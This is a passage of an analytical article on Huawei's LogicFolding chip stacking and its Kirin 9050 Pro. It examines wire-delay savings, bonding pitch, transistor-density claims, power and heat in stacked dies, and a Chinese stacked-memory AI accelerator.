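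Against this saving stands the cost of changing layers. A signal has to climb through the wiring above its transistor, cross the bond and go down through the wiring on the other side. Folding speeds up a path only if:

time saved on shorter wires > number of crossings × delay per crossing

Suppose a path takes 300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), of which buffered wires account for 120. Shortening those wires by 29% saves about 35 picoseconds. If each crossing adds 10 picoseconds, a path that crosses to the other layer and back saves 15, or 5%. A path that crosses four times becomes 5 picoseconds slower. The saving grows with wire length while the delay from each crossing stays roughly the same, so it makes sense to fold the longest paths and leave short ones on a single layer.

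### Why the bonding pitch has to be close to the wiring pitch

How long a signal takes to cross between layers depends partly on how far it has to travel sideways to reach a free pad. Huawei gives the spacing of its top wiring lines as 720 nm. If the pads were also 720 nm apart, every line could connect straight to the other layer, but if they are further apart, some signals need extra wire.

For example, 100 signals running side by side on the top wiring level might form a bundle 72 µm wide. At a bonding pitch of 9 µm, their 100 pads fill a square 90 µm on each side. The wires have to spread out to reach the pads and come together again on the other layer, which can use up much of what folding saved. At a pitch of 1.5 µm, the pads fit in a square 15 µm on each side.

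He Tingbo concludes that the bonding pitch should be less than about three times the pitch of the top metal, which means roughly 2 µm or less for 720 nm wiring. The Kirin 9050 Pro has a bonding pitch of 1.5 µm and a top metal pitch of 720 nm, a ratio of 2.1. With 9 µm bonds, the ratio would be 12.5. Huawei hopes to reach a ratio of 1 within three years.

The limit of 3 is a rule of thumb from Huawei's design studies, and it depends on which wires count as the top metal. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm on the top two wiring levels of the unstacked Kirin 9030, so Huawei must have changed the wiring for the stacked chip or be counting a lower level. Bonds at a 4.5 µm pitch above 1,920 nm wires would meet the limit, with a ratio of 2.3, but would provide only a ninth as many connections in the same area as Huawei's 1.5 µm bonds. The ratio is useful only if the top wires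 are fine enough to carry the signals that need to cross between the layers.

### What stacking can't replace

Shrinking a block to half its area also shortens its sides and wires by 29%, but it makes the wires thinner too. A wire with 0.7 times the length, width and height has 1.4 times the resistance and 0.7 times the capacitance, so its delay hardly changes. Folding is better for unbuffered wires because it doesn't change their thickness and can halve their delay.

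Shrinking has the advantage for transistors, because smaller ones use less energy for each switch. TSMC, for example, promises that N2A, its 2 nm process for cars, will be 15 to 20% faster than the 3 nm version at the same power. Folding a chip doesn't change its transistors, and He Tingbo describes the energy of the switching itself as "essentially unchanged".

| | Halving a block's area by shrinking | Folding it into two layers |
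|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² of footprint | doubles | doubles at best |
| Transistors per wafer | doubles | unchanged |
| Energy to switch a transistor | falls | unchanged |
| Average wire length | about 29% shorter | at most 29% shorter |
| Delay of an unbuffered wire | about the same | half at best |

Folding saves energy by shortening the wires. If wires make up 60% of the capacitance that a core has to charge, shortening them by 20% cuts its energy use by 12% at the same voltage. Much larger savings have to come from lowering the voltage. Designers can give up the speed that folding gained, since slower circuits need less voltage. They can also use the extra transistors to build two copies of a unit and run each at half the clock speed. The two copies together do as much work as one did before, and if the voltage can drop from 0.8 to 0.6 V, the energy for that work falls by 44%,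 because it depends on the square of the voltage.

A flat chip with twice the area could use the second method just as well, without any bonding. Stacking makes the method possible in a phone that has no room for a larger chip, but it does not make SMIC's transistors as efficient as TSMC's.

Density per footprint can hide this difference. Two stacked layers of N+3 would have about 227 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint by the Bohr metric, close to the 236 million of a single layer of TSMC's N2. But each layer would still have less than half of N2's density, and each chip would use two pieces of processed wafer instead of one. TSMC's customers can stack as well. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's way of counting to AMD's N2 die stacked on an N3P base and got a theoretical 460 million transistors per square millimetre.

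## What has Huawei claimed, and what does its first stacked chip show?

Huawei's biggest promise for stacking depends on counting transistors per unit of footprint. On 25 May 2026, Huawei's He Tingbo presented LogicFolding at ISCAS, an annual conference on circuit design, as part of a broader "tau scaling law". Huawei expects its best chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Tau Scaling Law* (2026).

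The paper He Tingbo posted the same day sets a target of 400 MTr/mm² and does not mention 1.4 nm. In the part about phone chips, she expects density to rise toward 400 between 2026 and 2035, but in the closing section she expects it to reach 400 by 2031. Huawei has since settled on 2031.

### Measuring progress in time

Engineers use the Greek letter τ (tau) for a time constant, roughly the time a circuit takes to respond to a change. He Tingbo argues that shrinking transistors was useful because it saved time. Smaller transistors switched faster, shorter wires delivered signals sooner, and a chip that held more had to fetch less from outside. She therefore proposes that chipmakers track time directly, at the level of the transistor, the circuit, the chip and the whole system. These delays range from about a picosecond for one transistor to about a second for a job in a data centre. Both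 shrinking transistors and folding a circuit to shorten its wires can reduce them.

She puts this into two formulas:

τ = f(τ of the transistor, τ of the circuit, τ of the chip, τ of the system)

τ of the next generation = τ of this generation ÷ α

Based on Huawei's experience, she puts the factor α at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving cars and up to 10 for AI systems.

This is sensible advice for a company that can't buy better lithography machines, but it is hard to treat as a law. Dennard's rules let an engineer calculate a transistor's new speed and power from how much it shrank. He Tingbo does not specify the function f, so nobody outside Huawei can calculate τ for a whole phone and check whether it fell by a factor of 1.3. She also concedes that τ is "a time law, not a joule law", so a machine could run ten times faster on ten times the power without breaking it.

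Her main evidence is the 381 chips that Huawei brought into volume production between May 2020, when Washington moved to cut it off from TSMC, and May 2026. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, calls all of them "Tau (τ) Scaling Law chips". They provide little evidence about stacking, because the first chip to make full use of LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out later, in autumn 2026. The Tau law also covers any reduction in any delay, so almost any new chip would fit it.

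### Rebuilding the density figure

The density claim is easier to check, because He Tingbo gives the formula:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Huawei's transistor densities for its flat chips can be reproduced from gate pitch and cell height. In a row of standard cells, each gate controls one transistor of each type, so a strip one gate pitch wide and one cell high has room for two. For N+3, the process used to make the flat Kirin 9030 Pro, Ahmad and Wagner's measurements give 2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm), or about 154 million transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²). Huawei gives 155. For the older N+2, the same formula gives 2 ÷ (63 nm × 252 nm), or 126 MTr/mm², the figure Huawei uses for its 2023 and 2024 chips.

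They are also 36% higher than the Bohr metric, which puts N+3 at 113.4. Huawei's formula counts the dummy gates between cells as working gates. A NAND gate on N+3 is three gate pitches wide and contains four transistors, but Huawei's formula gives six for the same area. Real chips are less dense still, because designers can't fill every row. He Tingbo puts the utilisation of Huawei's phone chips at 68%.

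The choice of density formula matters most for the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei puts at 238 MTr/mm². That nearly matches TrendForce's 236 for TSMC's N2, but TrendForce's figure fits the Bohr metric. Converting Huawei's figure to that metric with the ratio for N+3 (113.4 ÷ 154) gives about 175, a little below a single layer of Intel's 18A. Mixing sources can also exaggerate the gain from stacking. Notebookcheck, a hardware review site, compared the 238 with a density of 125 for the Kirin 9030 Pro, which makes it look as if Huawei nearly doubled its density in a year.

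By Huawei's own formula, the figure rises from 155 to 238, or 53.5%, which the company usually rounds up to 55%. Two full layers of N+3 would have doubled it to about 310. One reason for the shortfall is that the lower layer appears to use N+2, and one full layer of each would total only 281 (155 + 126). The Kirin reaches 85% of that.

TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, which summarises the revised paper He Tingbo posted in July, reports that the folded core covers 62.5% of the area of the old one. Its two layers together therefore use 125% of the old core's silicon area. If both cores have about the same number of transistors, density per footprint rose by a factor of 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.625), close to the 1.54 Huawei gives for the chip. So folding a core in two has so far used about a quarter more silicon than leaving it flat.

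### The roadmap to 2031

Huawei has also published yearly targets. The most complete list is in KOCPC's *Huawei's latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026). KOCPC is a Taiwanese gadget site, and its headline mistakes the bonding pitch for a process node. But its numbers match He Tingbo's own table where the two overlap, and Wccftech (2026) gives the same targets for 2031. The Bohr column below converts Huawei's densities using the ratio for N+3.

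| Year | Density per footprint, Huawei's formula (MTr/mm²) | Approximate Bohr equivalent | Fastest core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 126 | 93 | 2.65 GHz |
| 2025 | 155 | 113 | 2.75 GHz |
| 2026 | 238 | 175 | 3.1 GHz |
| 2027 | 252 | 186 | 3.39 GHz |
| 2028 | 266 | 196 | 3.71 GHz |
| 2029 | 277 | 204 | 4.0 GHz |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 | 4.3 GHz |
| 2031 | 400 or more | 295 | 5.0 GHz |

Every density target up to 2030 is below the roughly 310 that two full layers of N+3 would reach. Huawei could meet them by moving the lower layer to N+3 and folding more of the chip, without better lithography. The clock speed targets are more ambitious. In May, Huawei had working silicon only for the 2026 and 2027 chips, and Ahmad and Wagner point out that nobody outside the company knows how much power those chips need at their top speeds.

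Huawei's target density jumps by 37% in 2031, after yearly increases of 4 to 6%. Ahmad and Wagner think that implies a third layer, some use of EUV, or much denser individual layers. A simple proportional estimate supports the first explanation, since adding a third layer would raise density from 292 to 438. Denser layers could also meet the target, but only if SMIC reached the N+5 process that Ahmad and Wagner sketch, because two full layers of N+4 would reach only about 374. Either way, the 2031 target requires something Huawei has not shown.

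If Huawei reached its target, it could fairly claim the density of a 1.4 nm process per footprint. The target converts to 295 MTr/mm² on the Bohr scale, and TSMC says its A14 process will be at least 20% denser than N2, which works out to about 283 or more. But the stacked chips of TSMC's customers can be measured by footprint too. Ahmad and Wagner put AMD's MI450X, a 2026 chip, at 460 MTr/mm², which is about the sum of the densities of its two layers (236 for N2 and 224 for N3P) and more than one and a half times Huawei's 2031 target.

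The 460 figure is a theoretical maximum, because little of AMD's base layer is densely packed logic. Much the same is true of the Kirin's lower layer.

### Inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

The chip went on sale on 12 September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a triple-folding phone that costs 19,999 yuan (about $2,980), according to TechNode (2026). At the end of that month Kurnal Insights, which photographs and annotates chips, published the first images of its circuits. They show two dies, each measuring 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or 120.65 mm², according to Ifeng's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Together the dies contain 241 mm² of silicon, compared with about 140 mm² in the Kirin 9030 Pro. The new chip's footprint is 14% smaller, but the factory has to process 1.7 times as much silicon to make it.

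Geekerwan, a Chinese hardware review channel, had a laboratory slice the chip open, then rebuilt its interior as a 3D model. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die does the computing and appears to use SMIC's N+3 process, while the lower die appears to use N+2 and holds the cache, the input and output circuits and the clock generators. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes, but the finding fits He Tingbo's May paper, in which she says that LogicFolding sometimes bonds wafers from different nodes.

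Huawei split each major block across both dies, including the graphics processor, AI unit, image processor and modem. In the fastest CPU core, most of the execution units are on the upper die, and the two closest caches, L1 and L2, are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data.

This is coarser than the method He Tingbo describes, in which software assigns individual logic gates to one layer or the other. The die photograph shows mostly memory under logic, but it can't show where individual gates are, so some logic paths may also cross the bond. 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* reports that Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chip products, said at an October briefing that typical critical paths run between a core and its L1 and L2 caches, which is consistent with this pattern. He Tingbo calls this first version "deliberately conservative".

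The Kirin 9050 Pro still goes further than AMD's V-Cache, to which Bùi compares it. AMD stacks only L3, a large and relatively slow cache, while Huawei separates the core from its L1 cache, which the core must read within a few clock cycles. The chip is therefore good evidence that Huawei can split a core from its fastest memory, but much weaker evidence that it can stack dense logic on dense logic.

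Huawei says the two dies share more than 50 million bonds. This matches its other figures, since 444,000 bonds per square millimetre over 120.65 mm² is 53.6 million. Only about 5 million of the bonds carry signals. That is about 41,000 per square millimetre, still three times what Broadcom gets with face-to-face bonding.

The vias fit Huawei's description less well. Geekerwan counted about 80,000, and together with their keep-out zones they occupy about 8% of the lower die. That is roughly 120 µm² per via, nearly four times as much as on the AMD die in the previous section. At Huawei's stated pitch of under 6 µm, each via would need less than 36 µm². Either the keep-out zones are wider than the paper suggests or Huawei spread the vias out.

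Huawei has so far been able to get the bonding equipment. TechSoda quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, who says Huawei chose to bond whole wafers partly because machines that place single dies are under strict American, Dutch and Japanese controls. Wafer bonders from Austria's EV Group are easier to buy, and the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech have begun to supply bonding tools.

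### Do the speed and power claims hold up?

Huawei claims a top clock speed of 3.1 GHz, up 12.7% from 2.75 GHz. The Kirin 9000, the last flagship processor TSMC made for Huawei, ran at about the same speed in 2020, and He Tingbo writes that the clock "returns" to this level. She credits more than 5% of performance to a separate scheme that adjusts the timing of the clock signal after the chip is made. If that gain came through the clock speed, folding accounts for an increase of about 7%.

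The launch figures of 42% better overall and 24% better single-core performance sound larger because they compare the phone with its predecessor, which used the two-generations-old Kirin 9020 (TrendForce, *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day*, 2026). Ahmad and Wagner give that chip a top speed of 2.5 GHz, so the faster clock alone could explain the 24% (3.1 ÷ 2.5 = 1.24). Against the Kirin 9030 Pro, Huawei claims 25% more processor performance, which leaves about 11% after the clock increase. Better cache access, a newer core design or two extra threads could each explain some of that.

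The claim about core efficiency changed between versions of the paper. In May, He Tingbo wrote that power efficiency "improved by 41%", which means the same work takes 29% less energy (1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71). In the July abstract, she claimed a 41% reduction in power at equal performance, which means efficiency improved by 69% (1 ÷ 0.59 = 1.69). Huawei has used the July claim since.

The second version is plausible, given the voltages Huawei published with it. According to TechSoda, the core runs at 0.9 V instead of 1.1 V for the same performance, which by itself cuts power by a third ((0.9 ÷ 1.1)² = 0.67). To reach the claimed 41% saving, the core has to cut the remaining power by another 12%, either through shorter wires or by doing more work per clock cycle and so running slower. But the voltage can drop this far only if the core runs without its extra speed, so a buyer can't have the 3.1 GHz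 and the 41% saving at once. Huawei has not published the core's power at full speed. The 66% saving it claims for the AI unit comes with a clock 63% slower, according to TrendForce, so that unit must have grown a good deal.

He Tingbo reported a wire-length reduction of about 30% on a representative core in May and 20% on typical cores in September. The September figure fits the geometry better. If a core's footprint shrinks to 62.5% of its original area, its sides shrink to 79% of their original length (√0.625), so its average wire should be about 21% shorter.

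Independent testers have measured whole phones rather than single cores. In Geekerwan's tests, the Mate 90 Pro Max ran the game Genshin Impact at its maximum frame rate on about 4.2 W, according to *Kirin возвращается в большую игру* on the Russian site iXBT. That made it more efficient than some phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 and close to the iPhone 17 Pro Max. But it ran the game at 890p, and the comparison depends on each phone's resolution and settings. It ran another game, Wuthering Waves, at only 648p, too low for a fair comparison with rivals, but it was faster and used less power than its predecessor. A third game ran more than 10 frames per second faster while using about 0.4 W more. The best results came in games written for Huawei's operating system.

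In the battery test, the phone's average drain was only about 6% lower than the previous model's. It lasted 9 hours 56 minutes, 1 hour 42 minutes longer, but its battery is 13% larger. A phone's screen and radios use power whatever the processor does, so a 41% saving in one core may not show up in battery life.

These results make the Kirin 9050 Pro a clear improvement and bring it close to recent Android flagships in some games. They don't test the 41% figure, because they don't compare the core at equal performance on both chips. The single-core gap to Apple remains wide. Ahmad and Wagner found the fast core of Apple's M5, a laptop chip, 2.7 times as fast as the Kirin 9030 Pro's, and a 25% gain by Huawei would reduce that to about 2.2 times. In Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications praises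 the chip but concedes a single-core gap. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei has cut its lag behind Apple in phone chips from four years to three, according to Ifeng.

Huawei sells the chip only in its most expensive phones. The cheaper Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use flat processors. Xu said in October that Huawei already had the chip's successor, the 2027 Kirin, and that all tests so far had met expectations.

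### Is any of it new?

According to 聯合新聞網's *談華為半導體新突破 黃仁勳：台積電和台灣領先10年*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called LogicFolding a breakthrough for Huawei three days after the May announcement, because it can double or even quadruple the number of transistors without finer lines. He did not consider it a threat to TSMC, which has been stacking chips for almost ten years.

G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights was harsher, arguing in *The Chip Insider®–Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* that Huawei has "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". He says the idea of stacking logic on logic has been around for five decades but hasn't caught on because of cost and heat. By contrast, 周 reported that Bernstein's Qingyuan Lin called the announcement "another DeepSeek moment" for Chinese chips, a reference to the Chinese AI lab whose cheap models startled investors in early 2025.

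Chinese commentators objected to Huang in particular. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote that Nvidia's business interests made it hard for Huang to judge the matter fairly. VietTimes' *Jensen Huang* summarises an article on the portal Sina, which argued that packaging connects finished chips, while LogicFolding rearranges the gates inside a single chip from the design stage on.

The teardown partly supports each side. TSMC has sold hybrid bonding for years, and memory under logic is a familiar arrangement, so Huang and Hutcheson are right about the basic technique. But Huawei designed the two dies as one processor, and its bonds are six times closer together than those in AMD's products. Sina's description fits Huawei's plans better than the Kirin 9050 Pro, where the most important gates still appear to share a layer.

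To go further, Huawei needs design software that can place millions of gates across two layers at once. Hutcheson considers the state of Chinese design software the biggest unknown and thinks it could become disruptive. Huawei's chief architect has said a complete set of tools "could take several years", according to CGTN. Xu recalled that the team started without tools, design flows or methods. Ahmad and Wagner report that researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for LogicFolding, but it is still far from the full suites that Synopsys and Cadence sell. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* notes that Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI chips until about 2030.

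### Old logic on fast memory

Another Chinese company has already stacked an AI chip, using a different method. Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai startup founded in 2024, first appeared in public in July 2026, according to *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (Cao, 2026). Its chairman, Wei Shaojun, who is also a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argues that logic made with an old process can rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips if bonded directly to memory.

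The reasoning is that AI chips often wait for data. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model has to read essentially all of its parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters has to read 70 GB per token. Nvidia's H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its logic is. Stacking memory on the logic raises this limit by increasing bandwidth, because the connections can cover the whole surface of the chip instead of its edges.

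The company's first product, the DF1000, combines 14 nm logic with hybrid-bonded DRAM, which is ordinary working memory stacked in layers. Li (2026) points out in *China's Orient Computing unveils 14nm AI chip designed to bypass HBM constraints* that the chip avoids two American controls because it uses no high-bandwidth memory. The company says all its suppliers are Chinese. The table compares the chip's specifications, as listed in ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM*, with Nvidia's published figures. Computing speed is in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS) on 16-bit BF16 numbers.

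| Chip | Date | Logic process | Computing speed (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF1000 | 2026 | 14 nm | 520 | 6.4 |
| DF2000 | planned for about 2027 | 14 nm | 1,000 | 15 |
| DF3000 | planned for 2028 | not announced | 2,000 | 20 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 4 nm-class | 990 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 4 nm-class | 990 | 4.8 |

Wei's claim holds for bandwidth, which is a third higher on the DF1000 than on the H200. The chip's computing speed is about half of what Nvidia offered four years earlier. It could do well at serving a model to users, where bandwidth is often the limit, but would do worse at training, which needs far more arithmetic for each byte read. The company quotes 500 tokens a second on Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. With one-byte parameters, 6.4 TB/s allows only about 91 tokens a second for one user, so the figure must be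 a total for several users or rely on heavily compressed parameters. All the DF1000 numbers come from the company. In City News Service's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026), Wei promised that the next generation would reach the level of "mainstream international peers", with a finished design by the end of 2026.

As with LogicFolding, companies with newer processes can use the same method. The American startup d-Matrix has bonded 4 nm logic from TSMC to custom DRAM and says its card has a bandwidth of 100 TB/s, about 16 times the DF1000's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Its bonds are 36 µm apart, much farther apart than Huawei's. The card, due in 2027, holds only 32 GB, so a 70 GB model would need three. d-Matrix has not revealed who makes the memory.

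## Where does the heat go in a stacked chip?

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, and most of that heat leaves through one face. In a flat chip, the transistors sit on silicon, which conducts heat well, and the cooler or the phone's case is on the other side of the silicon. Folding a chip puts some of the transistors behind others. Heat from the layer further from the cooler has to cross its own wiring, the bond and the near layer's wiring before it reaches the near layer's silicon. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, the far layer is the lower die with the cache, so most of the computing circuits are in the layer nearer the cooler.

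Engineers have worried about heat for as long as they have tried to stack logic. Intel's stacked processor Lakefield left the market by 2021 after appearing in only two consumer products. Caixin Global (2026) blames heat and cost, the two obstacles Hutcheson also names. When He Tingbo presented LogicFolding in May 2026, the audience's doubts were almost all about heat, according to Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime.

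### How hot does the far layer get?

One formula covers most of the problem:

temperature rise = heat flow per area × thermal resistance

Power density, or heat flow per area, is the chip's power divided by its footprint. A layer's thermal resistance is its thickness divided by its thermal conductivity. The values below are typical, but the figure for the wiring can be off by a factor of two or more, depending on how much copper the wiring contains.

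| Layer | Thickness | Conductivity (W per m·°C) | Resistance (°C·cm² per W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon of a thinned die | 30 µm | 120 | 0.0025 |
| All the wiring on one die | 5 µm | 2 | 0.025 |
| Hybrid bond, counted as plain oxide | 2 µm | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| Solder bumps with filler between them | 30 µm | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Hybrid bonding helps heat escape because it replaces the solder and filler with a much thinner layer (*Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks*, 2026). The copper pads should lower the bond's resistance further. The wiring is a bigger obstacle because most of it is insulator. Heat from the far layer of a face-to-face stack crosses two sets of wiring and the bond, so the extra resistance is about 0.025 + 0.014 + 0.025 = 0.064.

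Averaged over a phone chip, the temperature difference between the layers is small. Geekerwan measured 4.2 W on the Mate 90 Pro Max in Genshin Impact, which was the power of the whole phone, according to HK01. Even if all of it came from the chip's 1.2 cm² footprint, the power density would be 3.5 W/cm², and at 0.064 °C per W/cm² the far layer would be about 0.2 °C hotter than the near one. The difference is larger at hot spots. The fast core of the previous Kirin draws about 4.5 W, and if it covers 3 mm², its power density is 150 W/cm². On the far layer it would run up to 10 °C hotter than on the near one, though heat spreading sideways through the silicon would reduce the difference.

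The tighter limit on a phone is how fast its case can shed heat. Still air carries away roughly 10 W per square metre for each degree the case is warmer than the air. A large phone has about 0.025 m² of surface, so it sheds about 0.25 W per degree, and 4.2 W warms it by about 17 °C. This warming depends on the total power, whichever layer the heat comes from, and Huawei's defence of stacking rests on cutting that power.

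An AI chip is much harder to cool. A single die that draws 1,000 W and has the maximum area of about 850 mm² has a power density of 118 W/cm², over thirty times the phone's. Such a die is close to current practice. 大原 (2026), in *AIの未来は「電力」で決まる？*, gives 1.8 to 2.3 kW for Nvidia's Rubin, which has two compute dies, and about 3.7 kW for the larger version planned for 2027. Assuming a good liquid cooler, with a total resistance of 0.3 °C·cm²/W between the silicon and the liquid, the flat die runs 35 °C hotter than the liquid.

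If the same circuits are folded into half the footprint at the same power, all 1,000 W must leave through 4.25 cm², so the near layer runs 235 × 0.3 = 71 °C above the liquid. The far layer's own 118 W/cm² adds another 118 × 0.064, or about 8 °C. With liquid at 40 °C, the hottest transistors go from 75 °C to about 118 °C, above the 100 °C or so at which processors usually slow themselves down. About 35 of those 43 extra degrees come from pushing the same heat through half the area. Only 8 come from crossing the bond and wiring, so even a perfect bond would lower the temperature by at most 8 °C.

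More layers make things worse quickly. If each layer gives off the same heat, the joint nearest the cooler carries the heat of every layer behind it, the next joint carries one layer less, and so on. With n layers, the furthest one is hotter than the nearest by:

(heat flow per layer) × (resistance of one joint) × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

If each layer gives off 118 W/cm², the joints between layers add 8 °C in a two-layer stack, 23 °C with three layers and 45 °C with four. The cooler adds another 35 °C per layer. Face-to-back joints have somewhat different thermal resistances, but the temperature rises in the same way. Huawei's plans for three or more layers therefore depend on each layer giving off much less heat.

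### Huawei's reply

He Tingbo answered the critics on 4 September 2026 in the paper *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* She accepts that heat from the lower layer still has to cross the upper one, but argues that a folded chip produces less heat, since "it is the travel that burns the majority of the energy". By travel she means sending data along wires rather than computing with it.

Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, explains her reasoning. In typical phone use, about 90% of a chip's power goes into switching, and leakage takes most of the rest. In modern chips, wires contribute more than transistors to the capacitance that is charged when a signal switches, so shortening the wires reduces the energy each signal uses. It also saves power in the clock network, which carries the timing signal to every flip-flop and switches at every tick, whether or not there is work to do. In one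 block, Huawei shortened the clock wiring by 28% and cut the number of clock buffers, which boost the signal, from 43,600 to 19,000.

Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed*, gives the power savings over the Kirin 9030 Pro at equal performance, when Huawei uses the time saved by folding to lower the voltage instead of raising the speed. Power fell by 66% in the AI unit, 58% in the graphics processor and 41% in the fastest CPU core on Huawei's own test. On Geekbench 6, a widely used public benchmark, the core's power fell by only 23%. Zhou says this ranking confirms the theory, because the blocks that move the most data saved the most power. But AI and graphics work is also the easiest to divide among many slow units, which would produce the same ranking.

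### How much comes from shorter wires?

Shorter wires can't save that much directly. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) reports that moving data takes more than 80% of the energy in a block of the chip. Even if all of that energy went into wires, making them 20% shorter would save only about 16% of the block's total. The 80% figure may not apply to phones, because Tian Feng connects it with large AI clusters, where data also has to travel between chips.

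Most of the CPU's power saving comes from lowering the voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 V, which cuts power by a third. The core also matched the old one's performance at a 9% lower clock speed, according to 聯合新聞網's *韜定律論文再更新！麒麟2026實測*. Together, the two changes cut power to 0.67 × 0.91 = 0.61 of the old level, which accounts for 39 points of the claimed 41% saving. The shorter wires may have saved somewhat more than the remaining 2 points, since the new core does about 10% more work per clock cycle and that takes extra switching. But they probably helped mainly by making the lower voltage and clock speed possible.

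The AI unit's energy saving came largely from extra hardware. Huawei replaced one large core and two small ones with four large cores, so each could run more slowly. Global Times' *Huawei paper reveals denser Kirin 2026 chip consumes less energy* gives the settings behind the 66% saving. The unit still performed 29 trillion operations a second, with a clock 63% slower and a voltage of 0.55 V instead of 0.85 V. The lower voltage alone saves 58% of the energy per operation ((0.55 ÷ 0.85)² = 0.42). Reaching 66% also requires each operation to move about 19% less charge, which is roughly what shorter wires could achieve.

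Zhou pairs the 66% saving with 0.7 V, but the unit runs at its top speed of 70 trillion operations a second at that voltage. There, the lower voltage cuts the energy per operation by only 32%, while the unit does 2.4 times as many operations, so it must draw more power than the old one. The increase is about 64% if the lower voltage is the only saving, and about 33% if each operation also moves 19% less charge. The same AI unit can therefore use a third of its predecessor's power or well over its predecessor's full power, depending on how fast the phone runs it.

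### Power per area

A folded circuit runs hotter if its power falls by a smaller share than its footprint, because more heat then leaves through each square millimetre. Huawei has published enough figures to test this for several blocks.

| Block, at equal performance | Power | Footprint | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit | −66% | about +26% (calculated) | −73% |
| Fastest CPU core, Huawei's test | −41% | −37.5% | −5.6% |
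| Fastest CPU core, Geekbench 6 | −23% | −37.5% | about +23% (calculated) |
| Signal processor, first folded version | −25% | −40% | +24% |
| Signal processor, 2027 version | −47% | not given | below the flat version |

The AI unit passes easily, but only because its footprint grew. Dividing its relative power by its relative power density (0.34 ÷ 0.27 = 1.26) gives a footprint about 26% larger. With two layers, the unit could contain up to 2.5 times as much silicon as before.

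The CPU core only just passes on Huawei's test. The 5.6% figure comes from He Tingbo's July paper, which ZeR0 translated into Chinese in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (2026). The same core fails on Geekbench 6, a public benchmark, because it uses 23% less power but has 37.5% less area, so it produces about 23% more heat per square millimetre.

The signal processor (DSP), which handles streams of data such as sound, also fails. It used 25% less power but shrank by 40%, so its power per unit area rose by about a quarter (0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25). He Tingbo published this result herself, which is to the paper's credit. She reports that a redesigned version for the 2027 Kirin fixes the problem.

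All these figures assume that the new chip runs no faster than the old one. The CPU core's top speed of 3.1 GHz was measured at 1.1 V, so running that fast gives up the voltage saving. If each clock cycle uses 3% less energy, the new core should then draw about 9% more power than the old core did at 2.75 GHz. Because it has 62.5% of the area, it would produce about 75% more heat per square millimetre. This is an estimate, but it agrees with He Tingbo's own warning, reported by 聯合新聞網, that a folded chip can exceed its predecessor's power density if designers use the spare time for speed.

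### What have outside testers measured?

Geekerwan's September test of the Mate XT 2 supports part of the power claim. At the same clock speed, the phone's CPU used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's, about what a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 V would save. But the chip may not run cooler. If the whole CPU shrank as much as its fastest core, it would still produce about 12% more heat per unit area while using 30% less power.

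The same test hinted at a heat limit, because the thin, triple-folding phone could not cool the chip well enough to show its full speed. But Huawei's operating system also held down the clocks of the faster cores, because the benchmark, Geekbench 7, had not yet been adapted to it. The testers estimated that the chip's true performance was 10 to 15% above the measured scores, but did not separate the two causes.

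The Mate 90 Pro Max has more room for cooling, and it held 60 frames a second in Genshin Impact throughout the October test. That's reassuring for a phone, although the game's 4.2 W is a moderate load. None of these tests shows the temperature inside the chip or how far its speed falls after half an hour of heavy work.

Huawei may have temperature data. ChinaXiv, the preprint site that hosts the September paper, describes it as containing temperature measurements as well as power figures. The detailed accounts by Yicai, Zhou and Global Times give power, voltage and power density but no temperatures. According to Yicai, He Tingbo says that total heat is not enough to judge a stacked chip by, because the temperature of the transistors and the location of the hot spots also matter. The public evidence shows that the Kirin can do the same work on less power, but not yet how hot its lower layer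 gets.

### Stacking an AI chip

A phone chip rarely runs its camera, modem, graphics and AI circuits at full power together, so designers can stack a busy block above an idle one. An AI chip consists largely of identical arithmetic units that all work at once, so it has few cool areas to stack with the hot ones.

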